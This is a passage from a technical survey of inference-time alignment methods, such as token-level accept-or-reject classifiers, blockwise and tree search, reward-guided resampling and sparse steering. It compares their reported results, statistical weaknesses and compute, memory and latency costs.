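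Zhang and colleagues assume a reference model with SFT when they describe the method, but they tested it on models that had been trained further. They left the suffix "Instruct" off the model names for brevity, and IAAR-Shanghai's *MARA AGENTS*, the page for the released classifiers, lists the Instruct version of all seven. The Llama models among them had already been through Meta's preference training. The classifiers therefore improved models that were already working assistants, and the results do not show that a 4-million-parameter classifier could turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

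In the appendix to *Token-level Accept or Reject*, raising the top-p cut-off from 0.7 to 0.9 increased Llama 3.1-8B's preference rate on PKU-SafeRLHF by 14 to 17 points. Raising top-k from 10 to 40 added only 2 to 4 points, which is within the noise for 199 prompts. The lower top-p apparently removed useful tokens before the classifier could accept them.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The preference rate can hide a loss of helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers for the Mistral models with different weights on the two scores and reported each quality separately. These are the results for Mistral-7B-v0.3 on PKU-SafeRLHF:

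| Helpfulness weight : harm weight | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | +29.7% | −9.1% | +10.6% |
| 2 : 1 | −17.4% | +50.8% | +17.1% |
| 1 : 1 | −31.7% | +54.3% | +11.6% |
| 0 : 1 | −39.7% | +65.8% | +13.1% |

As the relative weight on harm rises, harmlessness improves and helpfulness falls. Helpfulness fell at every step for all three Mistral models on all three test sets.

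The main results for Mistral use the 2:1 setting. Steering at this setting lowered helpfulness in eight of the nine tests, even though the combined preference rate was positive in all of them. The example above had 59 wins, 25 losses and 115 ties. These counts imply that about 90 of the ties were responses that scored as less harmful but also less helpful, which an operator who needs helpful answers might not count as ties.

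Llama's results are better in this respect. On HarmfulQA, 331 of the 488 responses from the steered Llama 3.1-8B scored higher on both qualities. Zhang and colleagues observe that many aligned models refuse adversarial prompts, which is safe but unhelpful. The classifier may have steered Llama from bare refusals towards safe answers with more content, but this can't be confirmed from the scores alone.

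The weights are part of the training reward, so an operator who wants a different balance has to train a new classifier. The methods in the previous section that add separate scores during generation don't require this retraining. LARA, Chittepu and colleagues' procedure for calculating a penalty from a limit on harm, could replace trial and error in choosing the ratio, but the operator would still have to retrain the classifier.

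### Using a classifier with another model

A classifier trained on one model can also steer other models. The one trained on Llama 3.1-8B raised Llama 3-8B's preference rate by 27% to 45%, somewhat less than a classifier trained for that model did. It raised the rates of the three Mistral models by 2% to 17%. Zhang and colleagues report average gains of 13.8%, 13.9% and 17.9% on the three test sets, but these averages include two cases in which the classifier steered the model it was trained on. Without those cases, the averages are 11.2%, 11.8% and 13.7%.

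Transfer between the two families is surprising because Meta and Mistral trained their models separately, so there is no obvious reason why the 500th number in a Llama hidden state should mean the same as the 500th number in a Mistral one. It is also odd that the classifier trained on Mistral-7B-v0.3 improved Llama 3-8B by 18% to 38%, much more than it improved Mistral-7B-v0.3 itself. Llama 3-8B's scores may be easy to raise, perhaps by almost any change to its usual wording. A classifier that accepted tokens at random, at the same average rate, would have tested this, but the paper includes no such control.

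The classifier also transfers only between models whose hidden states are the same length. All the models in this test have hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The smaller Llama models have shorter ones, which the same classifier could not take as input.

The results for Mistral-7B-v0.3 steered by its own classifier are also inconsistent. They are +17.1%, +16.0% and +11.1% in the main comparison, but +9.1%, +9.1% and +7.0% in the transfer test. The higher figures match the 2 : 1 setting, and the file that IAAR-Shanghai released for this model has "2_1" in its name. The lower figures match none of the four settings, and the paper does not explain them. They may come from a different training run, which would mean the transfer test used a weaker classifier.

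### Reweighting with a small language model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models*, use a much larger scorer. Their Residual Alignment Model (RAM) combines the frozen reference model with an aligner, a language model that has 1 or 3 billion parameters in the main experiments. If p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to a response, the target distribution is proportional to p × q. GenARM has the same form when beta is 1, but RAM trains and samples differently. It generates each token in three steps:

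1. Draw several candidate tokens at random from the reference model, using top-p truncation.
2. Look up the aligner's probability for each candidate.
3. Draw one candidate at random, with chances proportional to those probabilities.

MARA goes through a sorted list, whereas RAM samples its candidates, so likely tokens come up more often and p should affect the result along with q. The implementation that Liu and colleagues describe weakens this effect. It blocks every token that was not sampled and then samples from the aligner as usual, so a token sampled nine times counts no more than one sampled once. Suppose the reference model gives "it" a probability of 0.9 and "air" 0.1, and the aligner favours neither. The target distribution gives "air" a 10% chance. With ten samples, "air" comes up at least once 65% of the time and is then chosen half the time, so its actual chance is about 33%.

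The aligner trains on the loss

−log q(good answer) + alpha × log q(answer sampled from the reference model),

averaged over prompts. The first term is ordinary SFT. The second lowers the probability of answers that the reference model already tends to give, so that the aligner supplies what is missing. With preference data, the rejected response takes the place of the sampled one, and the reference model plays no part in the training.

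Liu and colleagues derive this loss from the SFT loss of the combined model. That SFT loss contains the logarithm of an average of q, which they replace with the average of log q, which is never larger. The result is a lower bound on the true loss, so minimising it does not guarantee that the true loss falls. Changing alpha from 0.00001 to 0.1 made little difference to win rates. At the low end of that range the second term almost vanishes, so most of the benefit may come from ordinary fine-tuning of the small model.

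As with GenARM, normalising at every token does not reproduce the target for whole responses. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that it does, but they treat the sum of p × q over next tokens as if it did not depend on the earlier text. Suppose both models give the first tokens A and B equal chances. After A, both give the same next token a probability of 1, so the sum is 1. After B, both give the same two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, so the sum is 0.5. The target for whole responses therefore gives A a probability of two thirds, while normalising at each token gives it one half.

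If an aligner has fewer than 7 billion parameters, the software ignores it and samples from the reference model whenever the KL divergence between the reference model's and the aligner's next-token distributions exceeds 0.1. Liu and colleagues treat a large divergence as a sign that the small model has failed. If the reference model is split 60 to 40 between two tokens, the software still uses an aligner split 40 to 60 (0.08 nats) but ignores one split 30 to 70 (0.19 nats). The rule protects fluency, but it also excludes the aligner where the two models disagree most, which could include the point where one would refuse a request and the other would comply.

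RAM doesn't need hidden states, but the two models must share a vocabulary. Even Llama 2 and Llama 3 have different vocabularies, and developers of closed models may not publish theirs.

The next table shows length-corrected win rates as judged by GPT-4. Each cell gives the reference model's win rate alone, then with the aligner. The opponent is GPT-4 itself for everyday instructions and the dataset's response for the other tests.

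| Reference model and aligner | Everyday instructions | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, 1B | 8.6 → 10.6 | 70.1 → 71.8 | 58.6 → 61.1 | 65.3 → 66.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, 1B | not tested | not tested | 68.0 → 72.2 | 73.1 → 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B with SFT, 3B | 17.5 → 17.9 | 66.9 → 71.6 | 61.5 → 64.8 | 61.0 → 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B with DPO, 3B | not tested | not tested | 74.5 → 75.4 | 71.4 → 74.8 |

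Most gains are a few points, and each test outside the everyday instructions had only 300 prompts, so any single result is weak evidence. But all twelve results are positive, and the judge was not used to train the aligner, so they are better evidence than MARA's scores.

Liu and colleagues also tried reference models warmed up on only a few thousand examples. For summaries, adding the 1B aligner to the warmed-up Llama raised its win rate from 65.7% to 70.2%, matching full SFT of the 8B model. For Qwen, the aligner closed less than a third of the gap to full SFT. Larger aligners helped only slightly. Across sizes from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the average improvement was 2.4% for Llama and 2.1% for Qwen.

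## Choosing among partial continuations

Candidates can also be passages, which are longer than single tokens but shorter than whole responses. A passage gives the scorer more text to judge than a token does, and if the generation goes wrong, only that passage has to be discarded instead of the complete response.

### Blockwise controlled decoding

Mudgal and colleagues built the simplest version on the value models from controlled decoding:

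1. Starting from the answer so far, the reference model draws K continuations of M tokens independently.
2. The value model scores the answer so far with each continuation attached.
3. The software appends the highest-scoring continuation and deletes the rest.
4. These steps repeat until the chosen continuation ends the response.

Every round is a best-of-K choice, so it adds at most log K − (K−1)/K nats of KL divergence. The rounds add up, and a response of L tokens therefore satisfies

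KL ≤ (log K − (K−1)/K) × (L/M, rounded up).

With K = 4 and M = 32, a response of 256 tokens has 8 blocks. Each block contributes up to 0.64 nats, for a total of up to 5.1 nats. Best-of-n would need about 440 complete draws to reach that total, whereas the blockwise method generates only as many tokens as four complete responses.

An idealised case explains the saving. Suppose each block adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the reward, with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer measures every amount exactly. Taking the best of 4 at each of the 8 blocks raises the reward by 8.2 on average. Taking the best of 4 complete responses raises it by only 2.9, because each response has to be taken whole, including its bad blocks. Taking the best of 440 complete responses raises it by 8.5.

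Real scorers are less exact. Mudgal and colleagues came closest to the ideal when they used response length as the reward. With PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, the blockwise method with K = 6 gave about the same length and KL bound as best-of-50. For helpfulness and harmlessness, and for Reddit summaries, it clearly beat the unsteered model but did not match best-of-n, probably because the value models agreed with human judges less often than the reward model used for best-of-n did. Without retraining, the value model steered two larger PaLM 2 models about as well as best-of-n did.

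Shorter blocks allow more choices for the same number of generated tokens. Halving M to 16 in the example doubles the KL bound to 10.2 nats and allows a poor continuation to be discarded sooner. But the scorer has less text to judge and more chances to be wrong. Mudgal and colleagues found that shorter blocks generally gave a lower win rate at the same KL bound, though they tested blocks of at most 32 tokens. The bound may explain part of this result, because it overstates the divergence when draws repeat, as four draws of a very short passage often do.

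### Scores from a pair of language models

Blockwise controlled decoding requires a trained value model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, get their score from two existing small models instead, one trained on preferences and the same model before that training. A partial response y gets the score

log P_tuned(y) − log P_untuned(y).

If the tuned model gives a passage a probability of 0.02 and the untuned model gives it 0.005, the score is log 4, or 1.39. If both models give another passage a probability of 0.03, it scores 0, even though it is more likely than the first passage under either model. Whatever the two small models have in common cancels out, leaving the effect of preference training.

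This difference can serve as a value model because the tilted distribution multiplies a prefix's reference probability by exp(beta × soft value), up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. If training made the small model match that distribution exactly, ranking prefixes by the difference would rank them by soft value. These values would still be based on the small model's continuations rather than the large model's.

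The search keeps W unfinished responses. In each round, the large model samples K continuations of each, and the search keeps the best W of the W × K results. The large and small models can have different vocabularies because the small models score finished pieces of text.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions, a pair of 7B models raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%. The win rate of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which outsiders can use only through an API, rose from 16.0% to 20.1%. On its own, the tuned 7B model wins about 10%. Best-of-n with the same score and number of samples helped little, if at all.

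The best number of responses to keep depends on the task. In the next table, a pair of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models steers GPT-2 XL five tokens at a time, always with 16 continuations per round. The numbers are average rewards from a separate model that defined the true preferences in the experiment.

| Responses kept | Continuations of each | Positive film reviews | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
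| 1 | 16 | 4.61 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.62 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.52 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.36 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 1 | 3.57 | −0.22 |

The last row is best-of-16, since it discards no candidates before the end. For film reviews, keeping only the highest-scoring candidate after every five tokens works well because a few words settle the tone. For summaries, this does no better than best-of-16, while keeping eight candidates does much better. Early scores are informative for summaries, but not reliable enough to justify keeping only one candidate.

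*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scores passages with the same kind of difference, here between a DPO-trained model and its SFT version, but weights the t-th token by 1/t so that the opening counts most. Its default search starts with 128 openings. After each quarter of the maximum length, it keeps the best 32 and draws four continuations from each.

With an SFT version of Llama 3 8B as the reference model, GPT-4 preferred TreeBoN's answers to best-of-128's in about 60% to 65% of comparisons on several sets of instructions. When TreeBoN started with only 8 openings, it won 55% against best-of-128 on AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions. These results depended on the scorer as well as the tree. With an ordinary reward model as the scorer, the same tree was only very slightly better than best-of-128, and with the tuned model's log-probability without the subtraction, it won just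 22%.

An operator who already has a DPO-trained 8B model could generate answers with it directly. TreeBoN won 55% to 58% of comparisons against beam search with that kind of model, a modest advantage given standard errors near 3 points.

### A larger model as scorer

In *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, Chegini and Feizi (2026) use a small model to write candidate 20-token passages and a larger ordinary model only to score them. One rule selects the passage with the highest average log-probability per token under the larger model. A contrastive rule first subtracts the small model's average, which favours passages that are more probable under the larger model than under the small one.

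The table gives accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the reference model, Qwen2.5-32B as the scorer, and 32 candidates. The process reward model is a 72B scorer trained to judge individual steps of a solution.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 55.6% | 52.8% | 19.1% |
| Majority vote among 32 answers | 79.7% | 63.0% | 26.1% |
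| Best-of-32 by the larger model's likelihood | 80.7% | 52.6% | 21.3% |
| Passages by the larger model's likelihood | 90.4% | 67.4% | 36.0% |
| Passages by the contrastive rule | 92.5% | 68.8% | 39.0% |
| Steps by the process reward model | 92.3% | 69.8% | 32.4% |
| Larger model alone | 94.8% | 78.0% | 50.0% |

The methods in the third and fourth rows use the same score and differ only in when they choose. On MATH, best-of-n fell from 55.8% with 8 candidates to 52.6% with 32, while choosing passages by that score improved results.

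Selecting passage by passage can also produce answers that a pool of complete responses would not contain. With 8 candidates per step, the contrastive rule solved 71.3% of GSM8K using Llama-3.2-1B guided by Llama-3.1-70B. Best-of-8 could have solved at most 70.5%, the small model's pass@8, so the margin is only 0.8 points.

Chegini and Feizi use passages of fixed length, rather than natural reasoning steps, to keep length from influencing the choice. The larger model gave longer steps higher scores even after averaging over tokens. Accuracy began to fall at 50 tokens per passage on GSM8K and Minerva, but on MATH it peaked at that length with the Qwen models.

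All of these tests use mathematics problems and two models from the same family. A stronger model's likelihood is a reasonable guide to whether a calculation is sound, but it may be a poor guide to whether advice is kind or safe, particularly if that model has had no preference training.

### Where to cut and when to discard

Cutting text every 32 tokens can leave the scorer with half a sentence. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CARDS, a method that ends a passage just before a token whose distribution has high entropy. The idea is that a model is usually confident within a unit of meaning and uncertain about how the next one begins. "Air scatters blue light" might be one passage and "more strongly than red" the next. Passages also have a maximum length, for example 32 tokens.

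An ordinary reward model then scores the whole answer so far. The software accepts the passage if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise accepts it with probability

exp(beta × (score − threshold)).

With beta at 1, a passage that scores one point below the threshold is accepted 37% of the time. After a rejection, the reference model samples another passage from the same position. The threshold rises as the response gets longer because longer prefixes tend to score higher. It starts near the reward model's score for the prompt alone and rises to a target that the operator sets. A single target for all prompts, like any fixed threshold, is poorly suited to a reward model trained only on comparisons.

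Li and colleagues report that their method takes about 70% less decoding time than earlier methods that steer during generation. GPT-4 and Claude 3 rated its responses better or tied in over 90% of comparisons.

*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) introduces speculative rejection, which stays closer to best-of-n. It starts perhaps 5,000 responses, far more than one GPU could finish. Whenever memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished responses and the software drops the lowest-scoring fraction, such as half. The remaining responses continue without branching, so the final answer is always one complete draw from the reference model.

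On AlpacaFarm, with Llama-3-8B and a 7B reward model, Sun and colleagues' method used one GPU to reach an average reward that best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach. They also had GPT-4-Turbo compare the method's answers with those from best-of-120. The method's length-corrected win rates were 73% for Mistral-7B, 78% for Llama-3-8B and 59% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 77%, 58% and 54% for best-of-3840.

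The 20-point lead for Llama-3-8B is puzzling because the method is meant to imitate best-of-n. A bigger pool is unlikely to explain it, since best-of-n's win rate had stopped rising by n = 3,840. Perhaps a response that has to score well at several points during generation is less likely to be selected through an error in its final score, but the experiment did not test this.

Qiu and colleagues compared three of these methods against best-of-16 at roughly equal numbers of generated tokens. With responses of up to 192 tokens, TreeBoN won 63% of comparisons, CARDS 51% and an early version of speculative rejection 50%. At 384 tokens, they won 55%, 50% and 49%. The test put CARDS and speculative rejection at a disadvantage, because CARDS ran with settings chosen for an older model and speculative rejection lost its main advantage by starting with only 19 responses.

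AdaSearch, described in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025), varies the number of candidates instead. It divides a 128-token response into four blocks and draws 64, 32, 16 and 8 candidates for them in turn, for the same total of 120 as drawing 30 for every block. After each block, it keeps the candidate a reward model picks and discards the rest. It draws the most candidates for the first block because scores vary most there. On 50 prompts, the variance in scores fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and by over 75% from the first to the fourth.

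The next table gives the win rates of Llama-3.1-8B's steered answers against its unsteered ones, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. For GSM8K, the blocks were twice as long and a process reward model did the scoring.

| Candidates per block | HH-RLHF | HarmfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 complete responses (best-of-30) | 68.7% | 75.4% | 62.7% |
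| 8, 16, 32, 64 | 73.2% | 84.7% | 60.7% |
| 30, 30, 30, 30 | 76.0% | 87.0% | 75.3% |
| 64, 32, 16, 8 | 81.0% | 88.3% | 83.3% |

On HarmfulQA, nearly all of the gain over best-of-30 comes from choosing block by block. The decaying schedule adds about a point there and more on the other two sets. The comparison holds the number of tokens equal, but not the strength of steering. Under the bound given earlier, the decaying schedule can move up to 8.7 nats from the reference model, while best-of-30 can move only up to 2.4.

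The pattern also has exceptions. Pythia-6.9B did best on GSM8K with a growing schedule, and a DPO-trained Llama did slightly better with one on HH-RLHF. With 300 prompts per test, differences of two or three points are weak evidence.

### How well early scores predict final ones

All these methods discard text based on an early score. Quamar and colleagues, using Llama-3.1-8B and a small reward model, found that the correlation between the early and final scores was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. The high correlation after the third block is unsurprising, because three quarters of the response is fixed by then. Kendall's tau, which compares how the two scores order pairs of responses, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. Ignoring ties, this means that the early score after one block ordered 71% of pairs the same way as the final score, and the score after three blocks did so for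 92%.

This is a problem for AdaSearch, which chooses among the most candidates when the score is least reliable. If the early and final scores of responses to a prompt are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.51, picking the best of 64 openings by early score raises the expected final score by about 1.2 standard deviations. Picking the best of five complete responses by final score would raise it by about as much.

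Sun and colleagues looked at 1,000 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to a request for help hacking into a bank account. The response with the highest final score, 8.19, had a score of 2.92 at token 256. Stopping every response that scored below 2.92 at that point would have saved about 85% of the tokens and kept the best response. But nobody knows that threshold in advance, and this prompt is an easy case because the first sentence usually determines whether the response is a refusal.

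The evidence conflicts on longer answers. Qiu and colleagues found little correlation when a reward model scored the first third of responses longer than 128 tokens, even when the cuts fell at the end of a unit of meaning. Li and colleagues, working with LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, found a strong correlation when they cut at uncertain tokens and a clearly weaker one when they cut at fixed lengths. The response lengths and reward models differed, which may explain some of the disagreement. Correlations over many prompts can also overstate how well a scorer chooses among answers to the same prompt, because they rise when every response to one prompt scores high and every response to another scores low.

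A cautious opening is easy to lose. Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets, and a reward model gives two candidates these scores:

| Opening | After 32 tokens | After 64 tokens | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, that is usually fine." | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| "That depends on which tablets you take." | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The second answer goes on to name the tablets that make ibuprofen risky and suggests asking a pharmacist. Best-of-2 returns this answer, but blockwise selection with K = 2 discards it after 32 tokens, and so does speculative rejection if it drops half the pool at that point. A search that keeps both openings for one more block finds the better answer.

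A good value model might also keep the cautious opening by scoring it on where it usually leads rather than how helpful it looks so far. But if that opening leads to a precise answer half the time and a vague one otherwise, no scorer can predict after 32 tokens which will follow. Selecting between the two answers is then possible only with longer blocks or more surviving candidates.

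## Compute, memory and delay

Developers do preference training once, but they must run selection for every answer. Selection requires passes through both the reference model and the scorer, uses memory for both, and delays the first text the user sees.

### Counting passes

A model needs about two operations per parameter to process one token, so a 500-token answer from a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 8 × 10^12 operations. The table shows how many tokens each model processes for such an answer. The scorer also has 8 billion parameters, except in the last row, where it is MARA's small classifier.

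| Method | Reference model | Scorer | Cost relative to one draw | Needed before any text appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 500 | 0 | 1 | One token |
| Best-of-16 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 32 | 16 complete answers and their scores |
| Best of 4 passages, 32 tokens each | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8 | Four passages and their scores |
| 20 candidate tokens, scored separately | 500 | 10,000 | 21 | One step and 20 scores |
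| All candidate tokens scored at once (FaRMA) | 500 | 500 | 2 | One step and one scorer pass |
| Accept or reject (MARA) | 650–750 | Negligible | 1.3–1.5 | One accepted token |

The ranking by delay is different. At each generation step, a GPU has to fetch all the model's weights from memory, and for a single answer this takes longer than the arithmetic. One fetch can serve 16 answers at once, so on an idle GPU best-of-16 may finish only a little later than a single draw. On a busy server, the extra draws take capacity from other users.

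Even on an idle GPU, best-of-n cannot show any text until the longest candidate is finished. At 50 tokens per second, the user waits ten seconds for a 500-token answer. Selecting among 32-token passages instead cuts the wait for the first text to about 0.6 seconds plus scoring time. Token-level methods show the first word almost immediately, but scoring delays every later word. A scorer can process a finished 500-token answer in one parallel pass, while steering it token by token takes 500 scoring steps in sequence.

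### Cached computation

All these counts assume that the software caches its work. For each token, a language model computes lists of numbers, called keys and values, that it needs again when it processes later tokens. In a one-directional model, these numbers depend only on the text up to that token, so they stay valid as the text grows and the software can store them. Without this cache, the model would process 1 + 2 + … + 500 = 125,250 tokens to write a 500-token answer.

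A scorer that reads text in one direction can also reuse its cached computation for earlier words. Deng and Raffel chose this kind of scorer for RAD, their method of reweighting candidate tokens, so that they could use caching. With k candidates at each of m steps, a scorer that rereads the text every time processes a number of tokens proportional to k × m², while a cached one processes k × m. For 20 candidates and 500 steps, that is about 2.5 million tokens compared with 10,000. A model that reads in both directions, such as BERT, can't reuse its computation this way because adding a word changes the values computed for all the earlier words.

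Deng and Raffel calculate that generation using RAD, with 20 candidates and the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small as scorer, takes 3.4 times as many operations for GPT-2 Large but only 1.03 times as many for LLaMA 65B. These figures don't measure running time. RAD also reduced toxicity less on LLaMA. Deng and Raffel suspect that the scores were distorted because GPT-2 and LLaMA split text into tokens differently, so they recommend a small scorer from the same family as the reference model.

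Caches take memory, though usually less than the scorer's weights. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8B scorer take 16 GB. Llama 3 8B's cache takes about 0.13 MB per token, or about 1 GB for 16 answers of 500 tokens. RAD's memory use grows with the number of candidates because the software copies the cache for each one. Best-of-n can load the scorer after generation, but token-level methods need both models in memory throughout. MARA's classifier takes about 9 MB.

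### When training becomes cheaper

Suppose an operator is choosing between best-of-16 and DPO for an 8B model and finds their answers equally good. For every answer, best-of-16 requires 15 extra draws and 16 scorings. Each takes 8 × 10^12 operations, which adds up to about 2.5 × 10^14 extra operations per answer.

If DPO trains on 60,000 preference pairs, with 700 tokens in each prompt and response together, one pass through the data covers 84 million tokens. Deng and Raffel cite the usual rule that the backward pass in training takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, which makes six operations per parameter and token, or 4.0 × 10^18 in total. DPO also runs the frozen original model on every sequence, which adds 1.3 × 10^18. The sum, 5.4 × 10^18, equals the extra compute that best-of-16 uses for about 22,000 answers. A service that answers one question per second reaches that number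 in six hours.

This calculation leaves out the compute needed to obtain the scorer. Training an 8B reward model on the same pairs would take 4.0 × 10^18 operations, which would use up three quarters of the saving before the system produced its first answer. The next table varies only the scorer.

| Scorer | Training cost | Extra cost per answer | Answers until DPO is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, already available | 0 | 2.5 × 10^14 | 22,000 |
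| 8B, trained on the same pairs | 4.0 × 10^18 | 2.5 × 10^14 | 5,400 |
| 1B, already available | 0 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 40,000 |
| 1B, trained on the same pairs | 0.5 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 36,000 |

A smaller scorer raises the break-even point, but only to 45,000 answers even if the scorer takes no compute to train or run, because each answer still needs 15 extra draws. Reusing the scorer also helps. If one 8B reward model serves five different 8B models, it replaces five DPO runs, and each model can give about 18,000 answers before training would have taken less compute.

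The result is very different for MARA. If it needs 1.3 to 1.5 passes per token, it adds at most 4 × 10^12 operations to an answer. According to the appendix to *Token-level Accept or Reject*, training took 20,000 episodes with responses of up to 512 tokens. If an episode is one response, generating the responses with an 8B model and scoring them with two 7B models takes about 5 × 10^17 operations, a tenth of what DPO training takes. DPO would then use less compute in total only after one to two million answers. This estimate excludes the compute for updating the classifier, which is hard to estimate from the published settings.

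The account leaves out the compute needed to process prompts during selection and assumes that every operation takes the same time. In practice, training usually makes better use of a GPU than generation does, which favours DPO further. Rashid and colleagues argue that training a reward model takes less compute than DPO, even when the models are the same size, because DPO has to run a second model. The operation counts support this, but their own training times do not. For summaries, the FaRMA scorer took 70 minutes on four A40 GPUs, or 280 GPU-minutes, while DPO took 150 minutes on one. They ran DPO with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

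### Measured speeds

FaRMA is much faster than earlier token-level methods because its network scores the whole vocabulary in one run. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, Rashid and colleagues measured an average of 2.99 seconds per summary for FaRMA and 19.4 seconds for the earlier methods. The reference model and the scorer were both versions of Llama-3.2-1B, running on a server with A40 and A100 GPUs. The table also gives the number of model calls per summary and the total time for 100 summaries. CARDS resamples passages until they pass a threshold.

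| Method | Reference model calls | Scorer calls | Minutes for 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | not given | 0 | 2 |
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 17 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 |
| Model trained with DPO | not given | 0 | 2 |

All three steering methods took about 0.03 seconds per call, which suggests that the software made the calls one after another. If ARGS had scored its ten candidates as one batch, the gap might have been much smaller. FaRMA still took more than twice as long as the DPO-trained model, which generates text as fast as the original model.

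Speed also depends on the settings. With a higher threshold, CARDS reached an average reward of 2.60, above FaRMA's 2.05, but took 78 minutes. In the dialogue test, halving the size of FaRMA's scorer cut the time from 5 minutes to 3 and the average reward from 1.80 to 1.41. The unsteered model scored 1.18.

*Token-level Accept or Reject* reports that MARA generated 31.41 tokens per second on one 80 GB H800 GPU, while Aligner, a 7B model that rewrites a finished answer, generated 20.63. At these speeds, 500 tokens take about 16 and 24 seconds. The paper gives no speed for the unsteered model, so its results don't show how much MARA slows generation. MARA's speed can also vary from token to token. With the widest cut-off in one experiment, the candidate list averaged about 30 tokens, and the classifier might reject nearly all of them before accepting one.

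### Steering only at uncertain tokens

Preference training changes relatively few tokens, so a method could avoid most of its computation by intervening only at those tokens. It would have to find them without running the trained model. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses the reference model's uncertainty as a guide.

Pretrained models were compared with their aligned versions, produced by instruction tuning or RLHF, to find positions where the aligned model's first choice was outside the pretrained model's top three. With Llama-2-70b on GSM8K, the pretrained model's top token had a probability below 0.5 at over 80% of these positions, but at only 11% of all positions. A low top-token probability is therefore a fairly efficient signal for when to intervene.

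Nudging works as follows:

1. The pretrained model generates text by greedy decoding.
2. When the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4, a small aligned model writes the next word.
3. The pretrained model continues from there.

The inserted words come from another model, so this isn't pure selection. They are mostly words such as "Great" or "Here", or the number that starts a list, and they make up about 10% of the text. Across 11 benchmarks, Llama-2-70b averaged 33.8% alone and 57.9% with nudging from Llama-2-7b-chat. Llama-2-7b-chat alone scored 42.5%, and the large chat model scored 56.7%. A larger nudging model added little, while a larger pretrained model helped a lot. The method exchanges whole words, so the two models don't need the same vocabulary.

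With caching, the nudged 70B model ran at 0.87 times its normal speed. Fei and colleagues also compared Nudging with proxy tuning, which uses two small models to adjust the large model's probabilities at every token. On 100 GSM8K problems, Nudging took 286 seconds and proxy tuning took 5,330, about 19 times as long. However, the software called the models through an API without caching, which is especially slow for a method that combines several models at every token. The 0.87 figure is therefore more useful for estimating speed in practice.

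Hu and colleagues asked the same question about value models, which score the reference model's own candidates. Their method, Sparse Inference-time Alignment, uses a gate to decide when the scorer runs. They tested four kinds:

- A random gate opens at a fixed share of positions.
- A positional gate opens for the first tokens of the response.
- An entropy gate opens when the next-token distribution is spread out, either in absolute terms or compared with the previous step.
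- An attention gate opens when the model's attention reaches far back in the text, which may mark the start of a new thought.

Absolute entropy worked best across nearly the whole range. The positional gate was competitive for harmful requests when few tokens were steered, but soon stopped improving and did worse on everyday instructions. This fits the entropy gate's behavior, since it opened mostly near the start of the response for harmful requests and throughout the response for everyday ones. The random gate did poorly, so steering fewer tokens is not enough by itself.

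The best entropy threshold was about 1 across models and tasks. In the earlier example, "it" had a probability of 0.50 after "The sky is blue because", and four other tokens shared the rest. The entropy is 1.28 nats, so this gate would open and the scorer could favour "air". Nudging with a threshold of 0.4 would leave "it" in place. Neither gate opens when the reference model is confident and wrong, for example when it begins to comply with a dangerous request.

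Steering about 20% of tokens usually matched best-of-8. Hu and colleagues report that this takes roughly 2 times the compute of ordinary generation, against 8 times for best-of-8. With ten candidates and a scorer as large as the reference model, scoring alone takes 2 times the compute, and the reference model's own pass brings the total to 3. By the same accounting, best-of-8 takes 16 times, so steering uses about a fifth of the compute of best-of-8, slightly less than the quarter they report.

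The comparison was somewhat uneven. Best-of-8 drew from the top 40 tokens at each step and the sparse method from the top 10, which probably gave the sparse method fewer incoherent candidates, especially with weak pretrained models. Best-of-8 also used the same value model to rank complete responses, although that model's training loss only required its scores to be right on average over a response.

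Sparse steering can also improve each draw in best-of-n, so fewer draws are needed. Hu and colleagues timed this combination at matched quality on an H200 GPU, processing 100 prompts one at a time.

| Reference model | Best-of-n, time | Combined, time | Best-of-n, memory | Combined, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.5 s | 10.7 s | 4.2 GB | 8.9 GB |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.4 s | 9.1 s | 8.6 GB | 19.7 GB |
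| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.5 s | 2.7 s | 7.0 GB | 14.6 GB |

The memory figures for best-of-n seem to leave out its scorer, since 4.2 GB is too little for two 1.7B models at two bytes per parameter. If best-of-n keeps its scorer loaded too, the real difference in memory is smaller.

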